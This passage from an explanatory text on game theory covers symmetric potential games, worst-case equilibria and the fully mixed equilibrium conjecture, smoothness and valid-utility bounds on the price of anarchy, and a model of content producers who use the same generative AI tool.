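To prove this, we first show that exchanging two players' strategies leaves the potential unchanged. For any profile $x$, let $x'$ be the same profile with the strategies of players $i$ and $j$ exchanged, and let $\Psi(x) = \Phi(x')$. When a player deviates from $x$, the corresponding player can make the same deviation from $x'$, and because the game is symmetric, both players' costs change by the same amount. So $\Psi$ is also an exact potential and differs from $\Phi$ by a constant. The constant is zero because $x' = x$ whenever $i$ and $j$ play the same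 strategy. Any reordering of the players is a series of such exchanges, so it also leaves the potential unchanged.

Now let $x$ be any equilibrium. There are $n!$ ways to reorder its strategies among the players. In the average of all these profiles, every player has the same strategy,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i,$$

which is available because the strategy set is convex. Writing $x_\pi$ for the profile after reordering $\pi$, convexity of the potential gives

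$$\Phi(\bar{x}, \dots, \bar{x}) \le \frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi \Phi(x_\pi) = \Phi(x).$$

Because the potential $\Phi$ is smooth and convex, the equilibrium $x$ minimises it. The averaged profile has no higher potential, so it is a minimiser too. No player can lower $\Phi$ by deviating from a minimiser, so the averaged profile is an equilibrium. By the third condition, it has the same social cost as $x$. We can take $x$ to be the worst equilibrium, so this proves the theorem.

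By the theorem, we need to find only one strategy instead of $n$. If ten firms each divide a load among three roads, a profile generally has 20 independent numbers, but a symmetric profile has only two. We can find the common strategy by minimising $\varphi(z) = \Phi(z, \dots, z)$. From a symmetric profile, $\Phi$ changes $n$ times as fast when all the players make the same move as when one of them makes it alone, so the minimisers of $\varphi$ are exactly the symmetric equilibria.

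Identical firms that split their load under affine costs meet all three conditions. On Pigou's two roads, for example, if $n$ such firms send a total load $x$ down the congestible road,

$$\varphi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)x^2 + 1 - x,$$

which is lowest at $x = n/(n+1)$, as we found earlier from the firms' marginal costs.

If we already know that a symmetric game has only one equilibrium, we don't need a potential to show that the equilibrium is symmetric. If it weren't, swapping two players' strategies would produce another equilibrium. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) uses this argument to calculate a price of anarchy. It turns a load-balancing network into parallel links, where earlier work had proved uniqueness, then solves for the symmetric equilibrium and uses its cost as the worst case.

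Symmetry can also improve efficiency guarantees considerably. *The Impact of Marginal Cost Pricing in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Miller, 2008) studies players who decide how much load to send and where to send it. Each player's payoff is the benefit of the load minus its price. If prices rise with load along a smooth, convex curve, an equilibrium with $n$ players achieves at least $2/(2n+1)$ of the greatest possible surplus. When the players are identical, the guarantee rises to $2n/(2n+1)$, which for ten players is about 95% instead of about 10%.

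Harks and Miller also state that games with identical players always have an exact potential, but the derivative test shows that this is false when prices are curved, as it did for firms with a fixed load. The averaging proof therefore doesn't cover these games, although comparing the players directly can still show that they behave alike.

### When the minimisers differ in social cost

In the pond example, each of the two neighbours bears a cost equal to the square of the other's contribution. This game meets the first two conditions but not the third, and its symmetric equilibrium has the lowest social cost of all its equilibria instead of the highest.

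Suppose we reverse the sign of the square, so that each neighbour benefits from the other's pumping:

$$\text{cost}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1)^2 - y^2, \qquad \text{cost}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1)^2 - x^2.$$

The potential and the equilibria stay the same, but the social cost of an equilibrium is now $-(x^2+y^2)$. This is $-1/2$ if the neighbours contribute equally and $-1$ if one of them does all the pumping. The symmetric equilibrium now has the highest social cost.

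Both cases follow from averaging. The minimisers of a convex potential form a convex set on which the potential is constant, so social cost can vary there only through the sum of the dummy terms. If that sum is convex, averaging an equilibrium over the players cannot raise its social cost, so some symmetric equilibrium has the lowest social cost of any equilibrium. If the sum is concave, averaging cannot lower the social cost, so some symmetric equilibrium has the highest. We could therefore weaken the third condition to require only that the sum of the dummy terms be concave on the set of minimisers. Searching among symmetric profiles would still find the worst case, even if the equilibria had different social costs.

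If each neighbour bears the other's contribution rather than its square, the original third condition holds. There are still infinitely many equilibria, but they all have social cost $x + y = 1$.

### Why mixed strategies don't supply convexity

The averaging step can fail when the players in a finite symmetric game randomise, because the expected potential is hardly ever convex, as we saw earlier. So although every such game has a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies, we cannot rely on randomisation to extend the theorem to all of them.

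Suppose two players each choose one of two identical roads, and each road costs its load.

| Profile | Expected potential | Social cost | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different roads | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both toss a fair coin | 2.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Same road | 3 | 4 | No |

If both players choose the same road, each has a cost of 2 and could reduce it to 1 by switching, so there is no symmetric pure equilibrium. If each instead picks a road by tossing a fair coin, they share a road half the time, and each has an expected cost of 1.5 on either road.

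There are two pure equilibria, depending on which player takes which road. If we average them, each player takes each road with probability 1/2. The proof of the theorem would require the potential of this profile to be at most 2, but it is 2.5, because the players choose independently and sometimes take the same road. If they used a single coin toss to choose between the two pure equilibria, they would never share a road and the potential would stay at 2.

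The symmetric equilibrium has the highest social cost of the game's three equilibria, so it gives the correct price of anarchy, 3/2, if we count mixed equilibria. If we count only pure equilibria, the price of anarchy is 1, so using the symmetric profile overestimates it. If the players could instead split their load, each would send half down each road, so both roads would have a load of exactly 1 and the social cost would be 2.

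### Is the fully mixed equilibrium the worst?

In the game with two identical roads, the symmetric equilibrium is the worst because the players collide more often. Researchers have asked whether this is true more generally. An equilibrium is fully mixed if every player chooses every link with positive probability. In a fully mixed equilibrium, identical players must all use the same probabilities, so the equilibrium is a symmetric profile.

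The *fully mixed Nash equilibrium conjecture* states that the fully mixed Nash equilibrium, if it exists, has the highest social cost of any Nash equilibrium. *Extreme Nash Equilibria* discusses the conjecture for players on parallel links, with social cost defined as the expected load on the busiest link. If the conjecture is true, one easily described profile gives the worst case. Whether it holds depends on the players and on the definition of social cost.

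| Players | Links | Social cost | Is the fully mixed equilibrium the worst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Costs that rise along a convex curve | Sum of players' costs | Yes |
| Identical | Costs that rise but not along a convex curve | Sum of players' costs | Not always |
| Identical | Two links that cost their load | Sum of a polynomial of each link's load | Yes |
| Different sizes | Identical links that cost their load | Expected load on the busiest link | Not always |

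*Nash Equilibria in Discrete Routing Games with Convex Latency Functions* (Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, 2004) proved the result for the sum of players' costs. The proof also averages strategies, but here averaging raises costs. Suppose two players choose a link with different probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Replacing both probabilities with their average leaves the expected number of players on the link unchanged, but makes it more likely that both or neither use it. If the link's cost is convex, the extra cost when both use it is at least as large as the saving when neither does.

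Take player $i$ in any equilibrium, and let $q_j$ be the average probability with which the others choose link $j$. Let $f_j$ be the corresponding probability in the fully mixed equilibrium. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so $q_j \le f_j$ on some link. Replacing each of the others' probabilities on that link with their average, and then raising the average to $f_j$, cannot lower player $i$'s expected cost there. Player $i$'s expected cost on that link is therefore at most their cost in the fully mixed equilibrium. Since they could choose that link, their cost in the original equilibrium is no higher either, and the same holds for every player.

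Some games have no fully mixed equilibrium because one link's cost is too high. Gairing and colleagues show that we can remove such links and that the fully mixed equilibrium on the remaining links still bounds the social cost of every equilibrium. In the earlier game with costs of 1 and 2 on A and 2 and 3 on B, removing B leaves both players on A at a social cost of 4, which is the worst case. The remaining profile is always an equilibrium of the full game, because a player alone on a removed link would have at least as high a cost as everyone else. So for identical players on parallel links with convex, increasing costs, the worst equilibrium is always a symmetric profile, although other equilibria may have a lower social cost.

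This makes the worst case easy to calculate. Suppose ten players choose among ten links, each of which costs the square of its load. In a pure equilibrium, every player is alone on a link and has a cost of 1, which is optimal. In the fully mixed equilibrium, each player chooses a link uniformly at random and has an expected cost of 4.42. As the numbers of players and links grow equally, this expected cost approaches 5. Gairing and colleagues show that when each link costs the $d$th power of its load, the price of anarchy can approach but never reach the Bell number $B_{d+1}$, the number of ways to divide $d+1$ objects into groups.

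The counterexample without convexity has four players and two identical links. We can set the costs for one to four users at 1, 2, 2.1 and 2.2. In every pure equilibrium, two players use each link, and the social cost is 8. If each player instead picks a link by tossing a fair coin, the expected social cost is 7.75. The cost of a link jumps when a second player joins but hardly rises after that, so a player's expected cost is lower when they are sometimes alone and sometimes crowded than when they always share with one other player.

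In *The Price of Anarchy for Polynomial Social Cost*, Gairing, Lücking and colleagues study games in which each player's cost is the load on their link, while social cost depends on a polynomial of each link's load. They prove the conjecture for identical players on two links. With more links, they show that the social cost of any equilibrium is at most $(1 + 1/(n-1))^d$ times that of the fully mixed one, where $d$ is the polynomial's degree. For 11 players and a quadratic, this means at most 21% more than the fully mixed equilibrium.

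*A Counterexample to the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium Conjecture* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) refuted the conjecture for players of different sizes when the social cost is the expected load on the busiest link. We can see how it fails in an example with ten identical machines. Three large jobs, each of size 1, choose among the first three machines at random. Each of the other seven machines holds many tiny jobs with a total size of 2/3.

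A large job expects a total load of $1 + 2/3$ on any machine, including itself, so it cannot gain by moving. The tiny jobs would face more load on the first three machines, so this is an equilibrium. The expected load on the busiest machine is about 1.89. In the fully mixed equilibrium, every job chooses among all ten machines at random. The tiny jobs then add about 0.47 to each machine, but the large jobs rarely share one, so the expected load on the busiest machine is only about 1.76.

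In the first equilibrium, the tiny jobs keep the large jobs together by making the other machines unattractive. The difference grows if $k$ large jobs choose among $k$ machines and tiny jobs fill many other machines. The expected load on the busiest machine then grows without limit as $k$ rises, while in the fully mixed equilibrium it stays near 2 or below. As Fischer and Vöcking conclude, the fully mixed equilibrium cannot be used to approximate the price of anarchy within reasonable factors.

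### Bounds that need no reduction

Computing the social cost of the worst pure equilibrium can be NP-hard even in symmetric games. Yang, Jia and Rinard (2022) prove this in *On the Impact of Player Capability on Congestion Games* for networks where all players have the same origin and destination and can use only a limited number of edges. In their proof, the worst equilibrium reaches a certain total delay only if a given list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums, and deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete.

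We can often bound the worst equilibrium without finding it, however. A game is *smooth* with parameters $\lambda$ and $\mu < 1$ if, for every two profiles $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i \text{cost}_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s).$$

This use of "smooth" has nothing to do with derivatives. The left-hand side adds up what each player would pay if they alone switched from $s$ to their strategy in $s^*$. If $s$ is an equilibrium, no player gains by switching, so this sum is at least $C(s)$. Rearranging gives

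$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*).$$

The earlier proof that the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 for affine costs used this argument with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$.

The same bound applies to mixed and correlated equilibria, because the inequality holds for every profile $s$ and therefore also on average when $s$ is random. The proof takes $s^*$ to be an optimal profile and uses only the fact that no player gains by always playing their strategy in $s^*$. In *Weighted Congestion Games*, Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden extend the method to players with different loads, for whom the best such bound with affine costs is about 2.618. They prove that, under mild conditions on the costs, the worst-case price of anarchy in these games is no higher for mixed or correlated equilibria than for pure ones.

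Bhawalkar and colleagues also prove that, as the number of players with equal loads grows, the highest price of anarchy in symmetric games approaches the highest in all congestion games with the same class of costs, so symmetry hardly helps in the worst case. This result is not limited to affine costs.

A bound for a whole class of games may be far above the worst case of a particular game. The general bound for the two players on identical roads is 5/2, but their price of anarchy is 3/2, even with mixed strategies. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) argues that games that exactly reach such a bound need fine-tuning, so they are unlikely to occur, even if a designer adds tolls.

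If costs are unrestricted, there may be no bound, as we saw with the square of resources. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) verifies both this result and the smoothness argument for pure equilibria in the proof assistant Lean.

For games in which players maximise payoffs, Adrian Vetta's *valid utility games* allow a similar argument. Welfare $W$ in these games must meet four conditions:

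- It never falls when another player joins.
- A newcomer adds no more to it when more players are already there.
- Each player's payoff is at least what they add to it.
- The players' payoffs sum to no more than the total welfare.

To bound an equilibrium $s$, imagine that $n$ newcomers join its players and play the optimal profile $s^*$. Total welfare is then at least $W(s^*)$. By the second condition, the newcomers add no more than the sum of what each would add by replacing the corresponding equilibrium player. By the third, each of these amounts is at most the payoff that player $i$ would get by switching to $s_i^*$, which is no higher than their equilibrium payoff. Since equilibrium payoffs sum to at most $W(s)$, we get

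$$W(s^*) \le W(s) + W(s) = 2\,W(s).$$

This argument requires neither a potential nor a symmetric equilibrium.

### Producers who use the same AI tool

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies a symmetric game with an exact potential, mainly through its symmetric equilibria. Each of $n$ producers uses the same generative AI tool to make one piece of content. There are $K$ types of content, and type $k$ has value $d_k$. If $C$ producers make type $k$, each earns $d_k/s(C)$, where $s$ increases with $C$. If they split the value equally, $s(C) = C$.

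Producers can vary their prompts and settings to make the tool's output more or less diverse, but they can't change how it ranks the types. A strategy is therefore a probability distribution in which no type is more likely than one that the tool ranks above it, and each producer draws a type independently from their chosen distribution. The strategies form a convex set, and averaging two of them gives the same distribution over types as randomising between them.

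Raghavan proves that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium. If the tool ranks the types by value, every type in use must offer the same expected payoff $U$. A type becomes less rewarding as other producers choose it more often, so $U$ determines the probability of each type. A higher $U$ means lower probabilities, and only one value of $U$ makes them add up to 1. We therefore only need to find that value of $U$, rather than search over all the producers' distributions.

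In one of the paper's examples, two producers share equally, and the two types have values 3 and 2. If the other producer makes type 1 with probability $p$, the symmetric equilibrium condition is

$$3\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{2}\right),$$

which gives $p = 4/5$. Each producer expects to earn 1.8, so welfare, the expected total value of the types that at least one of them makes, is 3.6.

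A calculation from the paper's definitions shows that there is also an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one producer always makes type 1 and the other makes each type with probability 1/2. The second producer's payoff is 1.5 from type 1 and 2 from type 2, so they would make only type 2 if they could, but the tool's ranking limits the probability of type 2 to 1/2. The first producer's expected payoff is then 2.25 from type 1 and 1.5 from type 2, so they also have no reason to change.

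| Profile | Probability of type 1 for each producer | Payoffs | Welfare | Expected potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 4/5 and 4/5 | 1.80 and 1.80 | 3.60 | 4.60 |
| Asymmetric equilibrium | 1 and 1/2 | 2.25 and 1.75 | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| Average of the asymmetric strategies | 3/4 and 3/4 | 1.84 and 1.84 | 3.69 | 4.59 |

Since these players maximise payoffs, the reduction theorem requires a concave potential. The potential here isn't concave, because averaging the asymmetric equilibrium over the players lowers it from 4.75 to 4.59. The averaged profile isn't an equilibrium either. The potential falls because, as with the two identical roads, players collide more often when they draw independently.

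In this example, the symmetric equilibrium has the lowest welfare, so it is the worst case, but it doesn't show how other equilibria compare with the optimum. Raghavan proves that the symmetric equilibrium is never more diverse than the best symmetric profile, which here gives type 1 a probability of 3/5 and has a welfare of 3.8. The asymmetric equilibrium doesn't suffer from too little diversity, because its welfare of 4 is the most that any profile can achieve with this ranking.

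With many producers, the difference matters less. For $s(C) = C^\gamma$ with finite $\gamma > 0$, Raghavan proves that the average strategy in any sequence of equilibria, symmetric or not, approaches the symmetric equilibrium as the number of producers $n$ grows, with a gap of order at most $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. With values 3 and 2 and equal sharing, the probability of type 1 in the symmetric equilibrium falls from 80% for two producers to about 68% for three, and approaches 60% as $n$ grows. In large markets, every equilibrium has an average near 60%, so both types are almost certain to appear and welfare approaches 5. Individual producers may still use different strategies, since the result concerns only their average.

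Raghavan also tested the model by having six small language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards valid answers nobody else gives. Each player could choose only the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a language model's answers are. Mixing the answers from two temperatures doesn't generally reproduce those from any single temperature, so the strategy set was no longer convex. Without convexity, there might be no equilibrium in which all players chose the same temperature, and for four players using Phi-3.5 there was none.

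The paper's bound on the price of anarchy avoids these difficulties. Raghavan shows that the theoretical model is a valid utility game, so the optimal welfare is at most twice that of any equilibrium, including asymmetric ones. The conditions for a valid utility game are easy to check with equal sharing. An additional producer never shrinks the set of types being made, and is less likely to add a new type when more producers are already active. A producer who adds a new type earns its full value, and the payoffs sum to the total value produced. No bound smaller than 2 holds for the whole model, because some games come arbitrarily close to 2 as the number of producers grows. In the example with values 3 and 2, the ratio is only $4/3.6$, or about 1.11.
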